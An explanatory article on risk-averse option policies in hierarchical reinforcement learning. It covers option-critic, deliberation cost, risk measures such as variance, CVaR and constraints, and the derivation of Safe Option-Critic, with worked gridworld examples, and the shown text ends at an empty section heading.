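# Safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning: risk-averse option policies and how they are tested

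## What are options, and how does an agent learn them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent works on more than one time scale. It picks a behaviour, such as crossing a room, and follows it for many small steps before picking again. The usual formal term for such a behaviour is "option". Researchers have tried to make these agents less prone to bad outcomes by penalising behaviour whose results vary a lot, training against faulty models of the world, or forbidding and blocking certain choices. Nearly all of these methods change part of the ordinary process for learning or choosing options, so this section describes that process first.

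### States, rewards and the TD error

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and observes a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.9, delaying a reward of 1 by ten steps reduces its contribution to the return to about 0.35.

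The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect on average from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. Values have a useful recursive property: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent can therefore correct its estimates after every step, without waiting for the episode to end. The correction runs on the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

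$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose an agent in a grid values its current cell at 0.50. It takes a step, receives no reward, and lands in a cell it values at 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22. The step turned out better than estimated, so the agent raises its estimate for the first cell, to 0.522 if the step size is 0.1. If the agent had landed in a cell valued at 0.30, the error would have been −0.23 and the estimate would have gone down. Over many visits, these changes cancel out and the estimate settles near an average, which does not show how widely the outcomes vary.

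Many methods learn both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the set of value estimates. The critic's estimates and errors determine which way the learning rule adjusts the actor.

### Options in a grid of four rooms

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the options framework. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal version of the setting above.) An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, an intra-option policy that chooses actions while the option runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state s. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, the termination function ends the option when the door is open, and the starting set contains only states with a door. A single action also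 counts as an option that always lasts one step.

Sutton and colleagues tested options in an environment that has become standard. Four rooms form a square, with a hallway cell in each wall between neighbouring rooms. The agent can go up, down, left or right, but a move succeeds two times in three; otherwise the agent goes in one of the other three directions. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. The agent has eight hallway options, two per room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two exits.

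The agent starts an episode in the upper-left corner, where two hallway options are available. A higher-level rule, the policy over options, picks the one that leads to the eastern exit. The option's own policy then chooses every move until the option ends. If a move fails and the agent slides down a row, the option continues from the new cell because β is 0 everywhere inside the room. When the agent reaches a hallway, even the wrong one, β is 1 and the option ends. Only then does the policy over options choose again. This pattern, in which an option keeps control until it ends, is called call-and-return execution.

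Learning works much as before, except that one update now spans a whole option:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here k is the number of steps the option took, r is the discounted reward it collected, and α is the step size. If an option runs for five steps without reward and ends in a hallway where the best next option is worth 0.80, the update moves the option's value towards 0.9⁵ × 0.80, or about 0.47. The update treats the option as a single unit, so a near miss on the third step doesn't affect it unless the reward reflected that near miss.

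The agent reached the goal much sooner with hallway options than with single moves, even in the first episode. This advantage depended on how well the options suited the task. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, agents with only hallway options did worse in the long run, because no hallway option led there and they could reach the goal only by chance while crossing the room.

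The same work already includes a way to stop an option that is no longer the best choice. At every step, the agent can compare the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again, and interrupt the option if choosing again is worth more. The proof that this improves expected return assumes that the agent knows these values.

### Option-critic: learning the options themselves

Someone had to write the hallway options by hand. Earlier methods for discovering options automatically mostly searched for useful subgoals and then learned a policy to reach each one, which can require as much data as solving the whole task. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that doesn't need subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent adjusts their policies and termination functions to increase the task's return.

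To do this it needs to know what an option is worth at each point of its run. Write ω for an option, π_ω for its policy, and π_Ω for the policy over options. Four values refer to one another:

$$Q_\Omega(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\omega}\big[Q_U(s,\omega,a)\big]$$

$$Q_U(s,\omega,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(\omega,s')\big]$$

$$U(\omega,s') = \beta_\omega(s')\, V_\Omega(s') + (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\, Q_\Omega(s',\omega)$$

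$$V_\Omega(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \pi_\Omega}\big[Q_\Omega(s,\omega)\big]$$

Q_Ω is the value of running option ω from state s, averaged over the actions the agent might take under the option's policy. Q_U is the value of taking one particular action while ω is running, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. 𝔼 is an average over whatever is written below it, which can be the option's actions, the possible next states, or the available options. U is the value of arriving in a new state with ω still active. The option continues with probability 1 − β and stops with probability β, after which the agent chooses again, so U is the average value of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities. V_Ω is the value of choosing an option anew.

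Suppose that in some state, continuing the option is worth 0.6, choosing a new option is worth 0.8, and the option stops with probability β = 0.25. The expected value is then U = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65. Raising β to 0.35 would increase U to 0.67, so the option should stop more often in this state. The learning rule for β repeatedly makes this kind of adjustment.

There are two such rules. Each one is the gradient of the expected return. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. For the intra-option policies, with parameters θ, Bacon and colleagues derived

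$$\sum_{s,\omega,a} \mu(s,\omega)\, Q_U(s,\omega,a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\omega(a \mid s)$$

The update makes actions with a high Q_U more likely. It weights each state-option pair by μ, which counts how often the agent visits that pair, with later visits discounted. Because Q_U includes rewards received after the option ends, each option is trained to improve performance on the whole task rather than on a separate objective.

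For the termination functions, with parameters ν, the gradient is

$$-\sum_{s',\omega} \mu(s',\omega)\, \big(Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')\big)\, \nabla_\nu\, \beta_\omega(s')$$

(The weighting μ is shifted by one time step here.) The term in brackets is the advantage of keeping the current option over choosing again. In the example it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and because of the minus sign in front, this raises the probability of stopping. When the current option is better than the average alternative, the formula lowers that probability and the option lasts longer.

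In the simplest version of the algorithm the critic learns Q_U from a TD error that allows for both possible continuations:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\max_{\omega'}Q_\Omega(s',\omega')\right] - Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

This quantity matters later, because *Safe Option-Critic* (2018), by Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, turns its variability into a penalty.

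Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four rooms. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random spot in the lower-right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered from the move faster than two methods that use only single actions. Before the move, it had learned about as fast as they did, while also learning its options from scratch. The learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had programmed the agent to treat doorways as special. With a deep neural network and eight options, option-critic also learned four Atari games from the screen image and scored higher than DQN, a well-known deep learning agent of the time, in three of them.

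Option-critic assumes that every option can start in every state, which Bacon and colleagues called perhaps its biggest remaining limitation. This is awkward for safety because the starting set is the natural place to specify where a behaviour must not begin, such as near a ledge, and under this assumption it excludes no states.

### Options that shrink, and a charge for switching

Without a correction, the termination gradient shortens options. Single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, so the return gives no reason to prefer long options. The formula also favors stopping. If the policy over options always takes the best option, V_Ω equals the highest option value, so the advantage of the running option is never positive. Small errors in the estimates are then enough to make stopping look attractive. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a small constant, 0.01, to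 the advantage.

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified that constant by arguing that choosing an option takes more computation than following one, so the agent should incur a penalty η, the deliberation cost, whenever it switches. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues with probability 0.9. The penalty acts as a margin in the termination gradient, where the bracket becomes Q_Ω − V_Ω + η. An option that is worse than a fresh choice by 0.01 now keeps running, while one that is worse by 0.2 still stops.

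They built the charge into A2OC (asynchronous advantage option-critic), a deep-network version of option-critic in which typically 16 copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. Without the charge, the probability of ending an option at each step soon rose to 100 per cent, so each option lasted one step and the agent was hierarchical in name only. Options lasted longer with the charge. In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, they ended mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction.

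The scores improved too, if unevenly. These are the final results for the simpler variant, which counts only the immediate charge and ignores charges further ahead:

| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

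A penalty of 0.02 scores higher than no penalty in all four games, but raising it to 0.03 loses part of that gain, and all of it in Breakout. In the variant that looks ahead, one setting scored zero in Hero. Harb and colleagues report a single number for each setting, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The finding that options disappear without a penalty is much more reliable.

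### Where options turn up now

The same difficulty also arises with options in large neural networks. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) write that option-critic methods tend to fail in practice and often converge to degenerate options. They instead trained a network to predict the next action of agents pursuing unknown goals, then trained a second network to steer the first one's internal activity. The second network learned to hold one steering signal for many steps and change it at sensible moments, much as an option runs and stops. Reinforcement learning over these signals solved tasks with rare rewards where ordinary fine-tuning failed, both in a gridworld and with a simulated four-legged robot.

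Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied option-critic, with its deliberation cost on switching, to large language models. Many of these models consist partly of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each piece of text. The choice of experts changes almost constantly, which is a problem when they do not all fit in memory. Shen and Henderson treated the set of experts in memory as an option and trained a controller with a deliberation cost on the open model gpt-oss-20b. With half of the experts available at a time, the switch rate on a set of mathematics problems fell from 58.6 to 4.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 71.5 to 64 per cent. They trained each setting once. The work does not address safety, but it shows that the method runs at a scale far beyond Atari.

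Some language-model agents that carry out tasks over many turns write themselves a subgoal, such as heating an object, and decide at each turn whether to keep it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that one such agent dropped a new subgoal on more than half of all turns. It kept a subgoal too long on about 15 per cent of turns in simulated household tasks. Penalising both faults raised a small model's success rate in the household tasks from 83.3 to 91.4 per cent. The size of that gain is quite uncertain, because each method had only three training runs (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 16 points), but the results show that when to stop is still an open question nine years after A2OC.

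### Why hierarchy might matter for safety

Options are appealing partly because they leave fewer decisions to check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so a 30-second mission contains 1,000 decisions. If the drone used skills that lasted three seconds each, a reviewer would have ten choices to check, and a person might be able to understand them. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), contrasts the forces at a robot's joints with steps like "reach the stairs", and suggests that people could follow and correct an agent's plan at the level of such steps. This works only to the extent that the label fits the behaviour. Options from option-critic have no labels, so somebody has to watch them run to find out what they do.

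Engineers could also reuse a thoroughly tested option in many tasks instead of starting over each time. But option-critic keeps changing its options as long as the agent learns, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Even if each option is safe, an agent that combines them may still be unsafe.

But an option also commits the agent to a course of action, which can be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating is harmless at each moment until the light turns red and the car is too close to brake in time. A check of single actions one step ahead would pass all of them. Klissarov and colleagues mention a milder case, in which a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door because it has no way to push and jiggle it. The deliberation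 cost is designed to make commitments longer. As a side effect, its margin keeps the agent in an option that it already rates as slightly worse than the alternatives.

Interruption and learned termination let an agent stop a bad option early, but only when the danger is reflected in the value estimates, which are averages. An option that always brings a return of 10 has the same value as one that brings 20 half of the time and 0 the other half. Option-critic therefore gives the agent no basis for choosing between them, or for stopping the second one early, even if a return of 0 means that the robot has fallen down the stairs.

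## What counts as risk, and which dangers does each measure miss?

An agent can prefer a steady option to an erratic one only if its designer expresses the difference as a number. Researchers have proposed several risk measures for this, and two of them can rank the same behaviours in opposite orders. This can happen in an imaginary gridworld where the agent steps into one of three cells, receives a reward, and the episode ends.

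- Cell A pays a normally distributed reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, so about two visits in three bring something between −15 and 15.
- Cell B pays −1,000 once in 10,000 visits and 0 the rest of the time. Its average is −0.1.
- Cell C always pays −20.

A risk-neutral agent, which maximises expected return, picks A, rates B almost as highly and stays out of C. Someone who knows that −1,000 stands for a wrecked robot might well rank B last. A risk-averse agent gives up some expected return to avoid outcomes that are variable or very bad. A has the most variable outcomes and B has the worst one, so it matters whether the designer measures variability or how bad the outcomes can get.

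### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of how the world works. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the difference with Tetris, where not yet knowing the rules is epistemic uncertainty and the random shape of the next piece is aleatoric. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes a gridworld hazard that never moves as an epistemic risk, because an agent that has learned where it is can walk around it. Cell C is such a hazard, but cells A and B remain random even for an agent that knows the whole grid.

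A risk-sensitive problem gives every outcome a probability and scores the whole distribution of returns. A robust problem starts from a set of models that might be true, usually without probabilities, and the best policy is the one with the best worst-case performance across those models. The revised 2021 version of *Safe Option-Critic* matches aleatoric uncertainty with risk-sensitive problems and epistemic uncertainty with robust ones, and classes its own method as risk-sensitive. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the usual robust objective takes the expected return within each model, so it does not account for how much returns vary by chance around that average. This is reasonable for a job that an agent repeats many times, since good and bad runs average out, but less so if one bad run destroys the machine.

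The matching is only a convention. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies risk-sensitive scoring to uncertainty from missing information, on the grounds that driving is nearly deterministic and most of a self-driving car's uncertainty is of this kind. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in different ways and need more concepts than the terms can cover. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not randomness and yet cannot be removed by more data of the same kind, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. For example, a robot could photograph a wooden floor a thousand times without learning whether a board will bear its weight, but could find out by pushing on the board once. Similarly, more hours in one simulator may not reduce some of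 an agent's uncertainty.

### Where the definitions came from

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), García and Fernández trace the idea of penalising variance to Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. In 1972 Howard and Matheson proposed maximising an exponential function of the return, which is nearly the same as penalising variance when the function's parameter is small. In 1994 Heger judged a policy by its worst possible outcome. In 2005 Nilim and El Ghaoui used the worst case over models of the world, and Geibel and Wysotzki used the probability of ending in an error state. CVaR, the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases, was still marginal in 2015, and an early algorithm for it had worked only in a decision problem with 14 states.

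Since then, researchers have shifted their emphasis to explicit limits. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, report that the most common approach now gives the agent a separate cost signal and caps the expected total cost while the agent maximises reward. They list variance and CVaR among the other quantities a designer can cap, and treat robust reinforcement learning as a related field that addresses a different problem.

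### Variance of the return and of the TD error

Write G for the return. Its variance is the average squared distance from its mean, and the usual way to use it is to subtract a multiple of it from the expected return:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[(G-\mathbb{E}[G])^2\big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(G)$$

The variance is 225 for A, about 100 for B and 0 for C. With λ = 0.1, the scores J are −22.5, −10.1 and −20, so the agent chooses B, the cell with the disaster. It does so for every λ between about 0.0008 and 0.2. Above 0.2 it prefers C, where it is certain to lose 20 points. That loss adds nothing to the variance and lowers J only through the expected return.

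Unusually high returns raise the variance as much as unusually low ones. Suppose a fourth cell, D, yields either −20 or +20 with equal probability. D is never worse than C and is often better, but its variance is 400, so it scores lower than C for any λ above 0.05. García and Fernández raise this objection and add that variance can understate rare, severe events, as happens with B.

*Safe Option-Critic* penalises a more local quantity. For an option ω in state s, it uses the variance of the TD error δ, and defines controllability as the negative of that variance:

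$$\operatorname{Var}(\delta \mid s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s,\omega] - \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s,\omega]\big)^2, \qquad C(s,\omega) = -\operatorname{Var}(\delta \mid s,\omega)$$

In the three cells the episode ends at once, so the TD error δ is the reward minus its estimated value, and with accurate estimates its variance equals that of the return. The two variances differ when the risky reward comes later. Suppose an option starts in an empty corridor and enters A on its second step. The first step always brings no reward and leads to a state worth 0, so the TD error there is always 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the same starting point has a variance of 0.81 × 225, or about 182. A penalty on the TD error reflects that danger only if it also covers the second step.

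The 2021 version drops the second term in the formula, leaving the average of δ², because the expected TD error approaches zero as the value estimates settle. Until they settle, the average reflects errors in those estimates as well as randomness. If the agent starts by valuing C at 0, its first visit produces an error of −20 and a square of 400, more than A's 225, although nothing about C is random. With a step size of 0.1, the square drops to about 49 after ten visits. The large early square discourages a bad choice in C's case, but it would equally discourage a cell that was better than expected by the same amount.

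### CVaR and the choice of fraction

To define CVaR, start with the value at risk, VaR. VaR at level u is the return that marks off the worst fraction u of cases. CVaR at level q averages all these values up to q:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_q(G) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \operatorname{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, use car accidents to show why CVaR's averaging matters. An uninsured driver has a 7.5 per cent chance of a $2,500 loss and a 0.5 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss. The 5 per cent VaR is −$2,500 and the 5 per cent CVaR is −$3,250. If the $10,000 loss is raised to $1 million, VaR does not change, but CVaR falls to −$102,250.

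CVaR handles some of the faults above better than variance does. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out four conditions that together make a risk measure "coherent". A prospect that is never worse than another must not score lower; adding a fixed sum to every return must add that sum to the score; multiplying every return by a positive number must multiply the score by that number; and a blend of two prospects must score at least the weighted average of their scores. CVaR meets all four conditions, but variance does not. CVaR therefore scores D no lower than C, as it should.

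But at 5 per cent, CVaR misses the disaster in B. The worst 5 per cent of 10,000 visits is 500 visits, of which one on average brings −1,000 and 499 bring 0, so the CVaR is −2. For A it is −30.9. Both variance and 5 per cent CVaR therefore rate the rare disaster as less risky than the noisy cell. At 1 per cent, the CVaR is still only −10 for B, against −40 for A. B falls below C once the fraction drops under 0.5 per cent and below A at about 0.2 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent its CVaR is the full −1,000. The choice of fraction therefore determines how rare a disaster must be for the agent to ignore it, and 5 per cent is far too large for an event that happens once in 10,000 visits.

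Grand-Clément also interprets CVaR as the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if it may multiply none of them by more than 1/q. At 5 per cent the maximum factor is 20, which raises the probability of B's disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 500 and gives an expected return of −2, the same figure as before. A risk-averse agent with known probabilities thus solves a kind of robust problem. In an episode with many steps, the factor of 20 applies to the whole sequence of events. Applying CVaR separately at each step allows a factor of 20 every time, or 400 over two steps, and may make the agent much more cautious.

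### The worst case over models

The robust objective takes the lowest expected return over a set M of possible models, and looks for the policy π that makes it as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in M} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,m}[G]$$

If the designer knows the three cells exactly, M contains one model and the measure is the expected return: 0 for A, −0.1 for B and −20 for C. B's possible disaster hardly affects its value. If the designer instead knows only that B's disaster rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in 20, B's worst-case expected return is −50 and C is the better choice, as it is whenever the range includes rates above one in 50. The result therefore depends on a range that somebody has to supply, and the measure gives no protection against a danger missing from every model in the set. Rigter warns that if the set is too wide, the agent sacrifices performance almost everywhere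 to guard against a very unlikely world.

Heger's older criterion is stricter still because it considers the worst outcome rather than the worst model. In an example that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return 1 point higher than another but a worst outcome 266 points lower. The criterion selects the safer policy, a choice most people would accept. Among the three cells, however, it cannot assign a value to A, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. García and Fernández consider the approach too restrictive in general, and cite Gaskett's tests in a gridworld with a cliff, where its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

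### The probability of breaking a rule

A constraint starts from an event that must not happen, whatever reward comes with it. Let c be 1 when the agent enters a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and let d be the highest acceptable probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

If the episode ends at the first violation and γ = 1, the left-hand side equals the probability of a violation. Discounting makes later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 50 contributes about 0.6 instead of 1.

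Which cell is safest depends on the rule. If it forbids losing more than 100 points, B breaks it once in 10,000 visits, C never does, and A's chance is below one in ten billion. If it forbids losing more than 15, A breaks it on 16 per cent of visits and C on every visit, so B is by far the safest. The limit also has to account for the number of episodes. B easily satisfies a limit of one violation per 1,000 episodes, but over 10,000 episodes its chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent.

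A separate cost signal has the advantage of not relying on the reward. If the designer of B had forgotten to give the disaster a reward of −1,000, B's variance and its CVaR at every fraction would be 0, but the cost signal would still record the wrecked robot.

However, many constrained methods use costs of different sizes and cap only their average. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) point out that such a cap gives rare catastrophes no extra weight. B's average loss of 0.1 would pass almost any limit. They cap the CVaR of the costs instead. For costs, the worst cases are the highest values, so the formula uses the other end of the distribution. In their test maze, a short path usually costs little but occasionally far exceeds the limit, and a longer path has a fixed, permitted cost. An earlier risk-averse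 method avoided the short path but failed to find the long one, so its agent never reached the goal.

Here are the results for the three cells together:

| Measure | A | B | C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return, or of the TD error with accurate estimates | 225 | 100 | 0 | C |
| 5% CVaR | −30.9 | −2 | −20 | B |
| 0.1% CVaR | −50.5 | −100 | −20 | C |
| Worst-case expected return, if B's disaster rate may be as high as 1 in 20 | 0 | −50 | −20 | A |
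| Probability of losing more than 100 | almost 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | C |
| Probability of losing more than 15 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 1 | B |

Each cell comes out safest at least once. The cells are the same in every row except one, where only the designer's knowledge of B changes.

### Why use variance at all?

Variance has practical merits despite its weaknesses. Estimating the variance of the TD error takes little extra computation, because an actor-critic agent already computes the error at every step. Estimating a 0.1 per cent CVaR directly is much harder, because only one episode in a thousand falls in the tail it averages over. The variance of the return takes more computation than that of the TD error, and many methods train a second critic to estimate it. Even so, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, value it because it avoids modelling the entire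 distribution of returns and leaves the practitioner with one weight to set.

Sometimes consistency is also the goal. A factory that makes the same part every day loses money when quality varies in either direction. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, Panda and colleagues report that a variance penalty cut the variability of the critical current, the largest current the material carries without resistance, by 74 per cent. When returns are close to normally distributed, the mean and variance also determine the tail, so the 5 per cent CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. But the returns that matter most for safety are those with rare disasters, and they are far from normally distributed.

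An agent has to estimate most of these quantities from experience, so changing the formula does not solve every problem. The chance that the agent has never met the disaster is 90 per cent after 1,000 visits to B and still 37 per cent after 10,000. Until the disaster happens, every visit brings 0, so the estimated variance, the estimated CVaR at every fraction and the observed rate of violations are also 0, and B looks like the safest cell in the grid. García and Fernández note the same difficulty with using TD methods to learn the probability of an error state, because the agent has to reach error states repeatedly, which for a helicopter means many crashes.

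## How does Safe Option-Critic discourage unpredictable behaviour?

The variance of the TD error is the easiest of these measures to estimate, and Safe Option-Critic builds on it. It adds to ordinary option-critic a penalty that grows with the squared TD error at the start of an episode. The penalty changes how options choose their actions, but not the rules for stopping an option or choosing the next one. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup adapted the idea from earlier work on agents without options.

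### Controllability as a guide to exploration

Exploration methods usually give an agent a bonus for trying things it knows little about, which can be dangerous for a machine that breaks. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, instead gave it a bonus for actions with predictable results. They called such actions controllable, and measured controllability by the average size of the TD error:

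$$C(s,a) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta|\;\big|\;s,a\,\big]$$

The agent estimates C for every state and action and updates the estimate after each step. It picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w C(s, a), where the designer sets the weight w. Because the agent stores Q and C separately, the designer can later set w to zero so that the agent chooses actions by Q alone.

Gehring and Precup tried this in an 18-by-18 grid with several slippery patches. An ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and a move out of a slippery cell gave between −12 and 10, also averaging −1. The agent with the bonus learned faster, and its returns varied less. They also tested it on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random winds. One bad action can crash a helicopter, so an agent that avoids unpredictable actions stays in the air longer and has more time to learn. With a weight of 50, the agent learned much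 faster at first, but it became too cautious and settled on a worse policy than it could have found.

In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain and colleagues replaced the absolute error with the squared error. Gehring and Precup had chosen the absolute error because a few extreme errors can dominate an estimate of variance, but for safety those extreme errors may be the ones that matter. In the three-cell example, the average absolute error is 12 for cell A, with its noisy rewards, and only 0.2 for cell B, with its rare loss of 1,000. Squaring the errors gives the rare loss far more weight, with variances of 225 for cell A and 100 for cell B.

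Gehring and Precup's method uses controllability to choose actions, so it counts wherever the agent acts. Safe Option-Critic instead includes controllability in the objective that the agent maximises, where it covers only the first state of an episode and the first option.

### The objective

Write s₀ for the first state and ω₀ for the option that the agent chooses there. In both versions of the method, the agent maximises

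$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\omega_0}\big[\,Q_\Omega(s_0,\omega_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,\omega_0)\,\big]$$

Safe Option-Critic maximises expected return plus controllability multiplied by a penalty weight ψ, averaged over the states in which episodes begin and the options chosen there. It defines controllability as the negative of the average squared TD error. At ψ = 0 the method is ordinary option-critic, and a larger ψ makes the agent give up more return for a more predictable first step.

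A designer could instead put a fixed limit on the variance. Jain and colleagues decided against this in the 2021 version because a limit requires assumptions about the environment or a number from the user. But the user also has to choose ψ, and the right value depends on the environment, as the corridor example below shows.

### Deriving the gradient

The 2021 version of *Safe Option-Critic* defines the TD error as

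$$\delta = R + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(\omega,s') - Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

R is the reward that the agent actually receives, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The next state therefore enters as an average over all the states that might follow. Q_U contains the same average, since it equals r(s, a), the expected reward, plus the discounted average value of the next state. The two averages cancel:

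$$\delta = R - r(s,a)$$

With exact values, the TD error δ is the difference between the reward received and the expected reward for that action. Changing the intra-option policies (parameters θ) or the termination functions (parameters ν) affects what happens later, but it shifts both averages in the TD error by the same amount, so the gradient of δ is zero with respect to both sets of parameters.

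The next step is the gradient of controllability. Written out over the actions available in the first state,

$$C(s_0,\omega_0) = -\sum_a \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0)\, \delta^2(s_0,\omega_0,a)$$

where δ² stands for the average squared error after action a. The product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta C = -\sum_a \delta^2\, \nabla_\theta \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0) \;-\; 2\sum_a \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0)\, \delta\, \nabla_\theta \delta$$

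The second term vanishes because the gradient of δ is zero. Adding ψ times the first to the option-critic gradient gives the rule for the intra-option policies:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s,\omega,a} \mu(s,\omega)\, Q_U(s,\omega,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\omega(a \mid s) \;-\; \psi \sum_a \delta^2(s_0,\omega_0,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0)$$

When learning, Safe Option-Critic uses Q_U − ψδ² as an action's value on the first step of an episode and Q_U alone on every later step.

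The 2018 version of *Safe Option-Critic* reaches the same formula through a longer derivation, in which the extra terms cancel near the end. Its TD error uses the expected reward r(s, a) instead of the received reward R, so with exact values δ is always zero and there is nothing to penalise. The revision corrects this flaw.

### Why the termination rule stays the same

The parameters ν could affect controllability only through δ, and the gradient of δ with respect to ν is zero. This is because the agent receives the reward before it decides whether to stop the option, so the decision cannot change how variable that reward is. Differentiating J with respect to ν therefore gives the same termination gradient as in option-critic.

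Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that each option handles safety through its own choice of actions. When an option ends, the agent only has to find the next option with the highest expected return. The policy over options has no penalty either, so, as in option-critic, it does not favour a steady option over an erratic one of equal value. The penalty can affect these decisions only indirectly, by changing how the options behave and therefore their values.

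### The algorithm

The 2021 pseudocode is for small problems, where the agent can store a separate value for every state, option and action. An episode runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the first state s₀ and chooses an option ω₀.
2. The running option chooses an action. The agent receives a reward and observes the next state.
3. The agent calculates the TD error δ from that reward and that state, allowing for both continuing and stopping the option.
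4. On the first step, it stores the action as a₀ and the squared error as δ̂. If it later returns to s₀ while running ω₀, it replaces both with the new ones.
5. It adds α_c δ to Q_U, where α_c is the critic's step size.
6. It updates the intra-option policies, then the termination functions.
7. If the option stops, the agent chooses another. Steps 2 to 7 repeat until the episode ends.

The update in step 6 for the intra-option policies is

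$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta \Big\{ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\,\big[Q_U(s,\omega,a) - Q_\Omega(s,\omega)\big] \;-\; \psi\,\hat\delta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\omega_0}(a_0 \mid s_0) \Big\}$$

Here α_θ is the policy's step size. The derivation sums over all actions, but the agent tries only one at a time, which is why the logarithms appear. The first part makes the latest action more likely if it is better than the option's average in that state. The second part makes the first action of the episode less likely, in proportion to its squared error.

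### Two routes to a goal

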